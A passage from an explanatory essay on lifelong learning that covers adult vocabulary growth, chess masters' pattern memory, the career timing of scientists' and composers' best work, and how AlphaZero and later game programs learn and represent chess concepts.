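For *How Many Words Do We Know?* (2016), Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues tested 221,268 people online with a list of 61,800 English lemmas. A lemma is the basic form of a word, so "display", "displays" and "displayed" count as one. Each test mixed 67 words from the list with 33 invented ones, and people marked the words they knew. To correct for guessing, the researchers subtracted the percentage of invented words each person marked from the percentage of real ones. Someone who marked 50 real words and one invented word would score 75 minus 3, or 72 per cent.

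The median 20-year-old native speaker of American English knew 68 per cent of the list, or 42,000 lemmas, and the median 60-year-old knew 78 per cent, or 48,200. The difference averages 155 lemmas a year, or about three a week. Children learn much faster. If they start at two, they must add about 2,300 lemmas a year to reach 42,000 by 20.

Many lemmas are closely related, so someone who knows "nominate" hardly needs to learn "nomination". Brysbaert and colleagues therefore also grouped the list into about 18,300 word families, each with one base word. The median 20-year-old knew 11,100 base words and the median 60-year-old 13,400. By this count, adults add about one base word a week, compared with nearly 12 a week in childhood.

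These figures compare different people at different ages, and 60-year-olds who volunteer for an online vocabulary test may be unusually fond of words. The test also gives credit for recognising a word, and Brysbaert and colleagues estimate that people can use fewer than half of the words they recognise. But the list leaves out most specialist terms, so a chemist could learn hundreds of technical words in mid-career without raising her score. The best 5 per cent of 60-year-olds knew at least 56,400 of the 61,800 lemmas, so their scores could rise little further.

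It is less clear when vocabulary stops growing. Hartshorne and Germine (2015), in *When Does Cognitive Functioning Peak?*, combined results from 48,537 online participants with published norms of standard intelligence and memory tests. According to MIT News, online vocabulary scores peaked in the late sixties or early seventies, while the norms of the Wechsler intelligence tests had suggested a peak in the late forties. Hartshorne and Germine think better education and more jobs that involve reading may explain the later peak. *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, an analysis of the newest Wechsler test, finds that verbal comprehension is highest between 45 and 54, remains fairly stable until the early seventies and is much lower at 80. As with the peak ages of chess players, the studies may disagree mainly because scores change little around the peak.

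The studies are also consistent with a long slowdown before the peak. In *Prevalence norms for 40,777 Catalan words*, a similar online study, scores rose by 3.8 percentage points between the ages of 20 and 30, by 1.7 between 40 and 50, and by 0.6 between 60 and 70. That is about 155 words a year in people's twenties and 25 a year in their sixties. Even 75-year-olds knew only about 70 per cent of the words on the list, so the slowdown was not due to running out of words to learn.

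### Reading and arithmetic in middle age

As in chess, comparing age groups can mislead about how individuals change. In an international test of adults' literacy and numeracy, average scores fall with age from about 30. *Age and cognitive skills* (Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues, 2025) used data from 3,263 people in Germany who took the test twice, about three and a half years apart. On average, people under 40 improved. By adding up the average changes at each age, the researchers estimated that literacy peaks at 46 and then declines slightly, while numeracy peaks at 41 and declines more. Older people scored lower in the comparison of age groups partly because their generations had never scored as high.

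The pattern depended on how often people said they used these skills, at work and at home, for tasks such as reading memos or calculating budgets. Among employed people with above-median use, average skills rose into the fifties and then levelled off, with no decline by 65, the oldest age in the data. Among those with below-median use, skills began to fall in the mid-thirties.

Hanushek and colleagues found this only after correcting for regression to the mean. Without the correction, frequent users, who tended to score high on the first test, seemed to lose numeracy after 40. But the study does not establish that use prevents decline. People who find reading easy may choose jobs that involve a lot of it, and they may also be healthier. The estimated peaks would also be too late if people did better on the second test simply because they were familiar with it.

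Literacy in this study means understanding and using written texts, which takes more than knowing words, so it can start to decline while vocabulary is still growing. A 60-year-old may know more words than ever but take longer to find the relevant sentence in a contract.

### Why new words become rarer

Even someone who never forgot anything would learn fewer new words each year, because most of the words in any book are ones an experienced reader has already met. Linguists describe this with Heaps' law:

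V = k × n^b

Here n is the total number of words in a body of text, counting repetitions, and V is the number of different words. The constants k and b depend on the text, and b is between 0 and 1. If b is 0.5, a hundred times as much reading yields only ten times as many different words.

Suppose a reader with a perfect memory reads the same amount every year and meets 10,000 different words in the first. With b at 0.5, she knows 20,000 words after four years and 100,000 after a hundred. She learns about 1,600 new words in her tenth year, 800 in her fortieth and 160 in her thousandth. Her progress never levels off, and it slows only because unfamiliar words become scarcer. So a slowdown is not evidence that a learner's memory is full. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* notes that researchers have not found an upper limit on how many words a person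 could learn.

The law would eventually fail in a language with a fixed stock of words, but people keep coining new ones. Brysbaert and colleagues describe a collection of about a trillion words from web pages that contained 13.6 million different forms, with no sign that new forms were running out. Many such forms would hardly count as English words. Nearby entries in an alphabetical list from Google Books include "ekiben" (a boxed meal sold at Japanese railway stations), the foreign word "ekonomisk" and the misspelling "ekstatic".

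Real people's vocabulary growth slows far more than the perfect reader's. Brysbaert and colleagues calculate that someone who gets all their language from conversation will have met about 84,000 different forms by the age of 20 and 157,000 by 60, an increase of 87 per cent. But the number of lemmas people know rises by only 15 per cent over those years. For three times as much language to produce such a small increase, b would have to be about 0.13, and doubling a vocabulary would then take more than 200 times as much reading. The gap exists partly because many of the forms people first meet later in life are names or errors, which the test leaves out. People also fail to learn many words they meet only once or twice, and they forget others.

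### How many patterns a chess master knows

Chess masters can look at a position from a real game for five seconds and then put most of the pieces back in the right places. In 1973, Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin tried to work out how many chunks, or familiar clusters of pieces, a player would need to know to do this. Their program, MAPP, learned such clusters and used them to rebuild positions. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *MAPP*, short-term memory holds only about seven chunks, so a player can rebuild the whole board only if about seven chunks cover it.

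MAPP only matched a good amateur, so Simon and Gilmartin had to extrapolate from its performance to estimate how many chunks a master needs, according to Gobet's *Chunks*. Gobet and Simon's *Expert Chess Memory* (1998) gives the original estimate as 10,000 to 100,000. Most later writers reduced this range to a single figure of 50,000.

The psychologist Dennis Holding thought that as few as 2,500 patterns might be enough. A castled king behind three pawns looks much the same on either side of the board and in either colour, so a player might store one general pattern instead of four specific ones. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested this by showing 25 players mirror images of real positions. Masters correctly replaced 77 per cent of the pieces when the left and right sides were in their normal places, but 63 per cent when they were reversed.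 Recall fell by about 10 percentage points across all the players, and by 11 in a program that stored every pattern on specific squares.

Players evidently remember where patterns belong, and Gobet and Simon concluded that an estimate of 50,000 chunks was not excessive, although the experiment did not count anyone's chunks. Swapping the White and Black sides made no reliable difference to the players, as Holding might have expected. It also made little difference to the program, which stored the colours separately, because the program had learned most common patterns in both. This part of the experiment therefore cannot show whether people store such patterns once for both colours or separately for each.

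A later model needed far more chunks. In *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon (2000) chose the number that roughly reproduced how well each class of player remembered positions after seeing them for five seconds. The model needed 500 chunks for strong club players, 10,000 for the next class up (experts), and 300,000 for masters, though its recall was still about 8 per cent lower than the masters'. Gobet and Simon acknowledged that they had no strong independent evidence of how many chunks masters have.

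Such estimates are bound to be imprecise. In the 1996 simulations, recall rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks, so a small difference in recall could correspond to a huge difference in knowledge. In the later model, increasing the number of chunks from 10,000 to 300,000 raised recall after a one-second look only from 44 to 55 per cent.

Masters could have had time to learn 300,000 chunks, the highest estimate. The model takes eight seconds to form a new chunk, so this many would take about 670 hours, and the average master in Buenos Aires had practised for about 11,000. The estimates come from comparing players of different strengths rather than following the same players as they age, so they do not show whether masters are still adding chunks at 50. If recall rises only with the logarithm of the number of chunks, a veteran could be learning as many patterns as ever while hardly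 improving on recall tests.

### From words and patterns to concepts

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram suggests that each common word corresponds roughly to a concept, which gives about 30,000 concepts for a typical human language. This may be reasonable for the words people learn as children, but many of the words adults learn are rare names for things they already understand. For example, anyone who knows about railway stations and packed lunches can understand "ekiben" from a one-line definition (a packed lunch sold at Japanese railway stations).

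People can also gain a concept without learning a new word. A physics student who learns that "work" means force multiplied by distance gains an important idea, but her vocabulary score stays the same because she had already marked "work" as known. Brysbaert and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect whether someone knows a word's other meanings. Vocabulary counts may therefore overstate how many concepts adults gain in some areas and miss new concepts entirely in others.

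In chess, a single concept can help players understand positions that share no familiar pattern. A "bad" bishop, for example, is one whose own pawns stand on squares of its colour and block its path. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes a study in which the psychologists David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang tested 79 players' memory for positions and their knowledge of openings and strategy. Players who knew more about chess remembered positions better, even after allowing for how much they had played. This suggests that hours of play are an incomplete measure of what players have learned, though it doesn't prove that knowing concepts improved their memory, since people with good memories may also learn more strategy.

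Gobet and Simon's theory includes templates, which are something between a chunk and a concept. A template has a fixed core of about a dozen pieces and empty slots for details that vary, and it can be linked to plans and strategic ideas. Gobet and Simon expected masters to have several thousand templates and thought each might take hours to learn. At three hours each, 3,000 templates would take 9,000 hours, which is most of the time the average master in Buenos Aires had spent practising. So the slow part of becoming a master may be organising patterns rather than collecting them.

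A genuinely new concept should not only add an item to memory but also let the learner predict or act correctly in cases she has not studied, including some that had seemed unrelated. A short definition in terms of ideas she already had should not have been enough to let her do this. The derivative in calculus meets both conditions. A student who has mastered it can treat the speed of a falling stone and the growth of a population as the same kind of problem, but few people can do that after only reading the definition.

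Artificial neural networks group similar inputs into what may be millions of clusters that have no names in any human language. Wolfram asks whether such a cluster is useful independently, or only at one particular place in the network. The same question applies to people. A doctor who notices that patients on one ward tend to worsen on Mondays has found a regularity, but it becomes a concept only if it helps her understand patients elsewhere, for instance by drawing attention to gaps in weekend care.

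New concepts can even reduce the number of separate things a person needs to know. Wolfram cites abstraction as a basic reason the number of concepts does not simply keep increasing, since one statement about big cats can replace separate statements about lions and tigers. Doctors once treated consumption, a wasting disease of the lungs, and scrofula, a swelling of the neck, as different illnesses. After Robert Koch identified the tuberculosis bacterium in 1882, they could recognise both as forms of one disease. A doctor who learned this had one fewer disease to remember and understood both conditions better.

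## Scientists and composers over long careers

Robert Koch announced the cause of tuberculosis at 38. Eight years later he announced a cure, tuberculin, which did not work. One career is weak evidence about careers in general, but scientists and composers leave dated lists of works, so researchers can check when thousands of them produced their most important ones. These lists are better evidence about forming new concepts than vocabulary scores are, because scientists and composers have to produce something new to succeed.

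### A stock of ideas that runs down

The psychologist Dean Simonton developed the best-known model of creative careers. In a summary of the 1997 version, Hambrick (1998) explains that each person starts with a creative potential, m, which is the number of workable combinations of ideas they could ever produce. They turn these into works in two steps. In ideation, they think of a combination and add it to their notebooks. In elaboration, they develop a notebook idea into a finished work. Ideation uses up the remaining potential at a rate a, and elaboration uses up the notebook ideas at a rate b. After t years of a career,

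works per year = m × ab/(b − a) × (e^(−at) − e^(−bt))

A composer with a potential of 300 works, an ideation rate of 0.04 and an elaboration rate of 0.05 would finish 2.4 works a year after five years, 4.9 at her peak after 22 years, 4.0 after 40 years and 2.5 after 60. Her output rises steeply, then falls much more slowly. After 40 years she would have finished about 160 works and have 80 unfinished ideas, with another 60 still to think of. UC Davis' *Piqued About Your Creative Peak in Life* reports Simonton's prediction that older people produce about half as much as at their peak, but more than in their first decade. The composer's output after 60 years fits this prediction, since it is about half her peak and more than the 2.2 works a year she averaged in her first ten years.

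The curve depends on career age, so someone who starts at 40 should peak 20 years later in life than someone who starts at 20. The rates at which people have and develop ideas depend on the field. Poets probably do both faster than novelists, so they should peak and burn out sooner. Differences in potential make one person's curve higher than another's at every stage. Times Higher Education's *Late blooming in STEM careers ‘almost never happens’* (2026) describes a study of 320,564 scientists that supports this last prediction, as very few of those who published little early in their careers rose to the top later. However, scientists who publish a lot early also get more grants and students, which help them keep publishing.

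A good fit to this formula would not show that people run out of ideas, because the model assumes that nobody adds to their potential after their career starts, so output has to fall eventually. Hambrick notes that researchers cannot measure someone's potential in advance and must infer it from their works. Swapping a and b also leaves the curve unchanged, so a composer who had nearly all her ideas early and developed them slowly could have the same record as one who was still having ideas at 70.

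### The best work comes at random

Simonton's model includes the equal-odds rule, under which the proportion of a person's works that succeed stays the same throughout a career. In 2016 the network scientist Roberta Sinatra and her colleagues reported a similar pattern in science. If a scientist writes 50 papers, the most cited one is equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Someone who publishes 40 of them in the first 20 years and ten in the next 20 therefore has an 80 per cent chance of writing the most cited one in the first half. On this account, older scientists produce less great work mainly because they publish less.

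Sinatra and colleagues described a paper's success with a simple formula:

citations in the first ten years = Q × p

Here p is the paper's luck and Q is the scientist's ability to turn ideas into highly cited papers. Q hardly changes over a career, which looks like a plateau from the first paper onward even if the scientist keeps improving. A paper has to add to what its field already knows, so a scientist whose work has the same impact in 2020 as in 1990 has probably learned a great deal in between, just as a chess player has to improve to keep the same rating against improving rivals.

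Steady citations could also hide a decline, because established scientists are better known and often have larger laboratories. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) cites evidence that scientists copy about 80 per cent of their citations from other papers' reference lists. It proposes that such copying could produce the differences between scientists that Sinatra and colleagues attributed to ability.

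The Scientist's *Younger Scientists Are More Innovative, Study Finds* reports a study by the economist Bruce Weinberg and colleagues that found biomedical researchers were most innovative early in their careers. They argue that averages can hide this decline because weaker researchers stop publishing sooner. This dropout cannot explain why a scientist's best paper falls at a random position among their papers, because Sinatra and colleagues looked at the order of papers within each career.

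Nobel laureates are a partial exception. According to *Scientific elite revisited* (2020), their prize-winning work tends to come early, but their other highly cited papers are spread randomly across their careers. The early timing may be because committees often take decades to honour a discovery and do not give the prize to the dead, so a scientist who makes a great discovery at 70 may not live long enough to win.

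### Hot streaks

A scientist's best papers may come at any time, but they tend to come close together. Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, studied artists' auction prices, directors' film ratings and scientists' citations. In all three fields the biggest hit fell at random in the sequence of works, but the second and third biggest were closer to it than expected by chance. Most people had a hot streak, a period of a few years in which their work was much more successful than usual, though they did not produce more than usual.

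A follow-up, *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021), looked at what people had been working on before their hot streaks. They tended to try a variety of styles or topics, then concentrate on one as the streak began. Neither exploring nor concentrating alone was associated with a streak. Perhaps people need to search widely to find a productive idea, then produce several works to develop it. They may also concentrate on a topic because their first work on it has succeeded.

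This pattern resembles the leaps of the Space Fortress players more than a smooth learning curve. If a streak can start with any work, a 60-year-old who is still publishing may not have had her best idea yet. But success may make the next discovery harder. *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024) finds that scientists with an early hot streak produced less disruptive work over their careers than those whose streak came later.

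### More connections, less disruption

Even if their chance of success stays the same, scientists may produce different kinds of new ideas as they age. Haochuan Cui, Lingfei Wu and James Evans have studied this in a series of papers. An early version, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (2022), found that the average paper in a scientist's reference lists was eight years old at the start of a career and 12 years old after four decades. Older scientists also stayed with familiar topics and more often criticised other people's papers.

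The latest version, published in *Science* in May 2026 with Yiling Lin as an added co-author, covers 12.5 million scientists. As scientists aged, their papers became more novel and less disruptive. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026), a University of Chicago account of the study, defines novelty as connecting previously unconnected areas of research and disruption as replacing old ideas with new ones.

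The researchers measured disruption from citations. Suppose that i later papers cite a paper but none of its references, j cite both the paper and some of its references, and k cite only the references. Then

disruption = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

A paper scores 1 if later papers cite it but never its references, and −1 if every later paper that cites either cites both.

Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site, reports that the paper a scientist cites most often over a career typically came out two years before their own first publication. Wu thinks people stick to the ideas and tastes they formed when young. But scientists could also cite early papers most because they have more time to cite them. A scientist has a whole career to cite a paper published just before it began, but only five years to cite one published five years before it ends. The steady rise in the age of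 references is better evidence for Wu's view, because a scientist who always cited the newest work would show no such rise.

Older references are not necessarily a bad sign, either. Milojević (2012), in *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior*, points out that newcomers may cite fewer foundational works simply because they know fewer of them.

### The dispute over the disruption index

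Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject Cui and colleagues' conclusions about disruption. A paper cited only three times can get a positive score if two of the citing papers cite none of its references, but that doesn't make it a breakthrough. In Cui and colleagues' data, the countries with the highest shares of positive scores in 2010 were Iraq, with 57.5 per cent, and Nigeria, with 56 per cent. China had 26.9 per cent, although its scientists had been publishing for about as long on average. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that scientists in small or poorly funded systems may simply have different citation habits.

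Larrègue and Gingras also dispute Cui and colleagues' conclusion that American scientists cited older literature because the United States ended mandatory retirement for professors in 1994. They reply that the gap with Britain in the age of cited literature was only about 0.3 years and was statistically significant in just two years. References had been getting older in both countries long before 1994.

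These objections seriously weaken the comparisons between countries and the retirement claim. They do less to weaken the evidence for a trend within careers, because a scientist's early and late papers usually belong to the same research system. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) found that four related measures all declined with career age. But all four use citations, so a change in how people cite older scientists could affect every one. For example, an established scientist often builds on her own well-known papers. If later researchers cite those papers alongside her new one, its disruption score falls, however original it is.

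Missing data may be another problem. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) describes a long argument over a 2023 *Nature* paper that reported that science as a whole had become much less disruptive since 1945. Vincent Holst and colleagues replied in 2026 that papers with no recorded references largely explain the decline. Such a paper scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because it has no recorded references for the citing paper to cite as well. The original researchers reject this criticism. If databases lack references for more of the older papers, the same error would make scientists look most disruptive at the start of their careers, unless researchers exclude such papers.

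In a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026, researchers including An Zeng of Beijing Normal University looked for persistently disruptive papers, which displaced earlier work and were not themselves displaced later. *Senior Scientists' Disruptive Results Last Longer*, a report in China Science Daily (Wang, 2026), gives the results for about 206,000 scientists with careers of more than 40 years. Their chance of publishing a highly disruptive paper fell over time, but their chance of publishing a persistently disruptive one rose from about 1 per cent to 2.2 per cent.

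Older scientists may have become better at telling which new ideas will last. They may also be famous enough for others to keep citing them, an explanation the researchers themselves offer. The psychologist Balazs Aczel told the newspaper that a young scientist with a disruptive idea may invite a senior one to be a co-author, so the list of authors does not show whose idea it was. This is a serious possibility, because Baten (2025) finds that teams with more first-time authors publish more disruptive papers.

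### Composers' later works

Composers should be easier to study in this respect because they usually work alone. In *Creative Development as Acquired Expertise*, Simonton (2000) reviews earlier research and concludes that composers and other creators do not raise their proportion of hits as they gain experience. In one of these studies, whether a symphony came early or late in the composer's output did not predict its popularity or its rating for aesthetic significance.

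Simonton then analysed 911 operas by 59 composers. An opera's success did not rise steadily with its composer's experience. If composing were like learning the violin, each opera should have been better than the last, or at least no worse. Simonton suggests that composers who specialise too much can suffer from a kind of overtraining, and that writing other kinds of music may protect them from it.

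Simonton's *Abstracts 1-199* includes his study of 1,919 works by 172 classical composers. The works they wrote shortly before they died tended to be shorter and have less original melodies, but they were more popular and scored higher for aesthetic significance. These differences remained after Simonton accounted for the composers' ages, so aging alone did not explain them. Perhaps composers who knew they were dying concentrated on what mattered most to them. Audiences and critics may also listen more generously to a piece when they know it was the composer's last.

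Composers may keep learning after their first decade even though their success rate stays flat. Audiences expect each opera to be new, so a composer needs new ideas just to do equally well. Composers also get poor feedback, much as therapists do. They cannot tell from applause or booing whether the audience was reacting to the second act, the soprano or the fashion of the year. A composer may know far more about music at 60 than at 30 and still be no better at predicting which opera will succeed.

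### Why new work might become rarer

Scientists or composers might produce less disruptive work, or less work altogether, as their careers go on for at least five reasons. These reasons lead to different predictions about people who start late or change fields.

| Explanation | Someone who starts late | Someone who changes fields |
|---|---|---|
| They run out of ideas | Declines later in life | Gets a fresh supply |
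| They are committed to early concepts | Declines later in life | Recovers if the old concepts matter less there |
| Administration takes their time | Declines when the duties begin | Recovers only if the duties end |
| They age | Declines at the usual age | Does not recover |
| Rewards favour safe or familiar work | Declines when the rewards change | Recovers only if the new work pays |

People who change fields are therefore especially informative. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, measured how quickly scientists enter new fields with Heaps' law, the formula for new words in a text:

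number of fields = k × (number of papers)^β

β was 0.72 for Herbert Simon, who worked on psychology, economics, computer science and chess, and 0.23 for the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi. At those rates, publishing ten times as many papers would mean working in about five times as many fields for Simon, but only 1.7 times as many for Abbiendi.

Lin and colleagues compared 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. The least specialised quarter, whom they call generalists, were more likely than the most specialised quarter to write highly disruptive papers at every career stage. Late in their careers, generalists were about as disruptive as specialists were at the start of theirs. Generalists also published fewer papers.

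The evidence from Lin and colleagues is too weak to establish their conclusion that moving between fields sustains innovation. Disruption declined with career age in all four groups, including the generalists. The generalists were also ahead from the start, before most of their moves, so they may have been unusually independent and would have done disruptive work in any field. To show that moving helps, researchers would need to compare the same scientists before and after a move, preferably when something outside their control, such as a laboratory closing, forced some of them to change fields.

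The rise in novelty is the best evidence against the view that scientists run out of ideas. Simonton's model treats ideas as combinations, so a scientist who was running out should find fewer unusual combinations over time, but Cui and colleagues found that scientists find more. Older scientists know more things they can connect, and apparently they keep connecting them.

Commitment to early concepts fits the data better. Generalists' most cited references tended to come from later in their careers than specialists'. In Cui and colleagues' 2022 analysis, scientists who moved to a new institution, changed topics or worked with younger colleagues cited newer literature than those who did not. However, people already losing interest in their old ideas may be more likely to move.

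Ageing is unlikely to be the main cause of the shift towards older references. Cui and colleagues found that the shift begins with a scientist's first papers, when most scientists are in their twenties or thirties. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008), an earlier study of professors, puts the start at about age 41, which is also early for a decline in mental ability to have much effect. Ageing may still explain some of the fall in output later in life.

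If scientists begin citing older papers at around 40, administrative work would explain the change better, since many run a laboratory by then. Steimer reports that leadership and reviewing leave senior researchers less time to keep up with new work. Professors who head a department for a few years could provide a good test. If lack of time is the problem, they should cite newer papers again after they step down.

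Rewards clearly have some effect. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) finds that the timing of American professors' most cited papers is not random around tenure, when a university makes their job permanent, as it is for scientists outside that system. After tenure, professors write more novel papers but fewer highly cited ones. They evidently had unusual ideas that they were not pursuing, or not publishing, while their jobs were at risk. Success can also tie people to their old work. In Cui and colleagues' 2022 data, the works scientists cited grew older faster if their own most cited paper came in their first five years than if it came after 20 years. Evans compares scientists with early successes to ageing musicians whose fans only want to hear the hits.

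## AlphaZero: what a program learns from millions of games

Ageing, administrative duties and fame complicate every record of a long human career. A computer program has none of these problems and can practise far more than any person. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 as a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules, without human games or advice on strategy. It played tens of millions of games of chess in nine hours of training.

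### Learning by self-play

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with a forecast of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The search uses both to look ahead. The network's settings start out random, so the first games are nonsense. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, training then repeats four steps:

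1. Before each move, the search tries out 800 continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions.
2. The program picks a move, usually one that the search has visited often, and plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's preferences and its forecasts come closer to the actual results.
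4. The adjusted network plays the next games.

Apart from a small term that keeps the network's settings from growing too large, the adjustments reduce this error:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here v is the forecast and z is the actual result. For each move, p is the network's probability and π is the share of the search's visits, and the sum covers all moves. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 per cent and forecasts a result of 0.2, but 60 per cent of the search's visits then go to that move and the program wins. Training will raise the probability towards 60 per cent and the forecast towards 1.

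The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the network has slightly stronger play to imitate. Because it plays itself, its opponent is always equally strong, even as it improves. Few human players get such well-matched practice with such reliable feedback.

### Thirty thousand years of chess

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training. A person playing four games a day would need about 30,000 years to match that. The busiest tournament player in FIDE's records played 2,607 rated games in 22 years, or about one for every 17,000 of AlphaZero's.

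The comparison looks different when measured in computing time. AlphaZero spent about 40 milliseconds on each move, and DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to play many games at once. A single chip would have needed about five years to play the same games.

AlphaZero also learned much less from each game than a person does. DeepMind measured training in steps, each of which adjusts the network using 4,096 positions. The chess run had 700,000 steps and averaged about 63 games per step. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studied similar runs and found that the network's choice of first move stayed close to random for the first 25,000 steps, or about a thousand years of play. The network learned the value of the pieces mostly between steps 10,000 and 30,000, whereas a child hears in the first lesson that a queen is worth more than a knight.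 Thirty thousand years of AlphaZero's games are therefore equivalent to far fewer years of human study.

### Where the strength curve flattens

AlphaZero's rating rose steeply at first. After 300,000 steps, or about four hours, it passed the rating of Stockfish, the leading chess program at the time. The curve on Silver and colleagues' graph is nearly flat after that.

In McGrath and colleagues' data, the slowdown starts earlier. They played versions of AlphaZero from different points in training against each other, using two sets of openings. Doubling the training from 32,000 to 64,000 steps added about 350 Elo points, but doubling it again to 128,000 added only about 140. This is a sharper slowdown than a logarithmic curve, on which each doubling would add the same number of points.

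AlphaZero was level with Stockfish at step 300,000 of its training. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), the fully trained program won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839, a lead of about 52 Elo points. In an earlier match of 100 games, its lead was about 100 points. The remaining 400,000 steps, or some 17,000 years of games, therefore seem to have added only 50 to 100 points. This estimate is imprecise because the programs had one second per move when DeepMind measured AlphaZero's progress during training and much longer in the matches.

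AlphaZero may still have had more to learn when its rating flattened. Strong programs draw most of their games, which keeps their ratings close together even when one plays better. Three times during the run, DeepMind also cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the network, to a tenth of its previous value. Late training was therefore bound to change the network less. The network's fixed size may also have left little room for more knowledge.

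### More games, larger networks and better methods

Published training records for later programs help distinguish these explanations because they cover many years. KataGo, the Go program that researchers used to grade professionals' moves, began its current public training run in November 2020. By November 2026, volunteers' computers had contributed 106 million games, which would take a person 73,000 years at four games a day. KataGo was still improving, since its newest network was also its strongest.

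More games alone probably explain little of the recent improvement. A contributor to the forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* recommends extrapolating KataGo's progress by comparing its strength with the logarithm of the amount of data. If strength rises linearly with that logarithm, each doubling of the data adds about the same number of points. KataGo had already played nearly 60 million games before May 2024, so its total number of games less than doubled over the following two and a half years. Nobody has measured the effect of those games separately, because the developers changed the networks at the same time.

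There is better evidence that improved training methods help. In March 2026, KataGo's developers announced a strong new network that a volunteer had trained mostly on existing public games, using a different method of adjusting the network. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page describes another network that users improved by lowering the learning rate much further than the official run had. In April 2025 it was probably as strong as the official networks or slightly stronger. The official networks could evidently have played better without more experience.

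Larger networks also help, but they take longer to evaluate each position. When KataGo's developers introduced a larger network in May 2024, tests suggested that it would beat its predecessor even with the same total thinking time. But a better design can make up for a smaller size. In January 2023, a new design matched the largest existing network while running faster. In July 2026, the developers released KataGo's first transformers, networks with the same basic design as today's language models, and described them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. By September, they suspected that training problems were still holding the transformers back.

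The clearest measurement of the gain from a better design comes from Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that applies AlphaZero's approach to chess. *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that the project's best transformer was 270 Elo points stronger than its best network of the older type when both played without search, even though the transformer was smaller and needed less computation.

The best chess programs are still improving too. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, gained up to 46 points on the previous major version, with a new network design that receives information about threats directly. AlphaZero's plateau in 2017 was therefore not the limit of how well chess can be played. A program may be close to the limit of its method while much better play is still possible, as was true of high jumpers before Fosbury.

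### Human concepts inside the network

Researchers can examine a program's concepts more directly than a person's. McGrath and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that human players use. They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. The concepts ranged from simple ones, such as whether a player has both bishops, to complex ones, such as how safe the king is. They took many from Stockfish's scoring rules and wrote another 116 themselves.

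For each concept, they trained a probe, a simple formula that tries to work out the concept's value from the network's internal activity:

estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The z's are the 16,384 numbers that one layer of the network produces for a position. The researchers chose the weights w and the constant b using up to 100,000 positions from human games, while penalising formulas that used many of the z's. They then tested the probe on 30,000 new positions, and repeated this for all 20 layers and at many points in training. To check that the network's computation had contributed to the result, they also tried to read the concepts directly from the board.

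From about step 32,000 of training, many concepts became much easier to detect in AlphaZero's network. By step 64,000, a probe could explain more than 75 per cent of the variance in Stockfish's overall score for a position. Material began to influence AlphaZero's forecasts at about step 16,000, followed by king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) from about step 32,000. After 128,000 steps, the values it gave the pieces settled near those in chess books.

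Before seeing the other results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the study, examined games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training and noticed a similar order. He thought that the version from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 because it evaluated material better, and that the next two improvements were mainly in king safety and in judging which attacks would work.

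AlphaZero reached ideas that human players already knew, but by a different route. In the oldest recorded games, nearly everyone opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players tried more alternatives over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety in bits, which can be converted into a number of equally popular first moves. For humans, that number rose from about 1.3 before 1800 to 3.7 at the end of the twentieth century. AlphaZero started with all 20 possible moves and narrowed to the equivalent of seven or eight. Chance also played a part. After one common opening, AlphaZero strongly preferred one reply for Black in two of four training runs and preferred another in the other two, although according to chess theory the replies are about equally good.

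For many concepts, the probes stopped becoming more accurate at around step 128,000, well before AlphaZero passed Stockfish in the 2017 run. Its later progress may therefore have come from learning when each concept matters, or from acquiring patterns that have no human name, rather than from forming clearer versions of these human concepts.

The probes could not find such patterns because they tested only for concepts that the researchers had already listed. They also missed some familiar concepts, such as the number of pawns on the same colour as a bishop, which makes a bishop "bad" and which the probes could not read reliably. The network may not represent this number, or it may spread it over more of its activity than the probes could use. Even a successful probe cannot show that the network uses a concept to choose its moves, because the probe might have detected something that merely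 tends to accompany the concept.

Some concepts were detectable in AlphaZero's early layers but became harder to detect in later ones. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found the same in a grandmaster-level transformer. Probes identified human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts that people do not have, or they may encode human concepts in a form that simple probes cannot detect. McGrath and colleagues also split AlphaZero's activity into 720 recurring patterns without specifying any concepts in advance, and could not explain most of those in the later layers.

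### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

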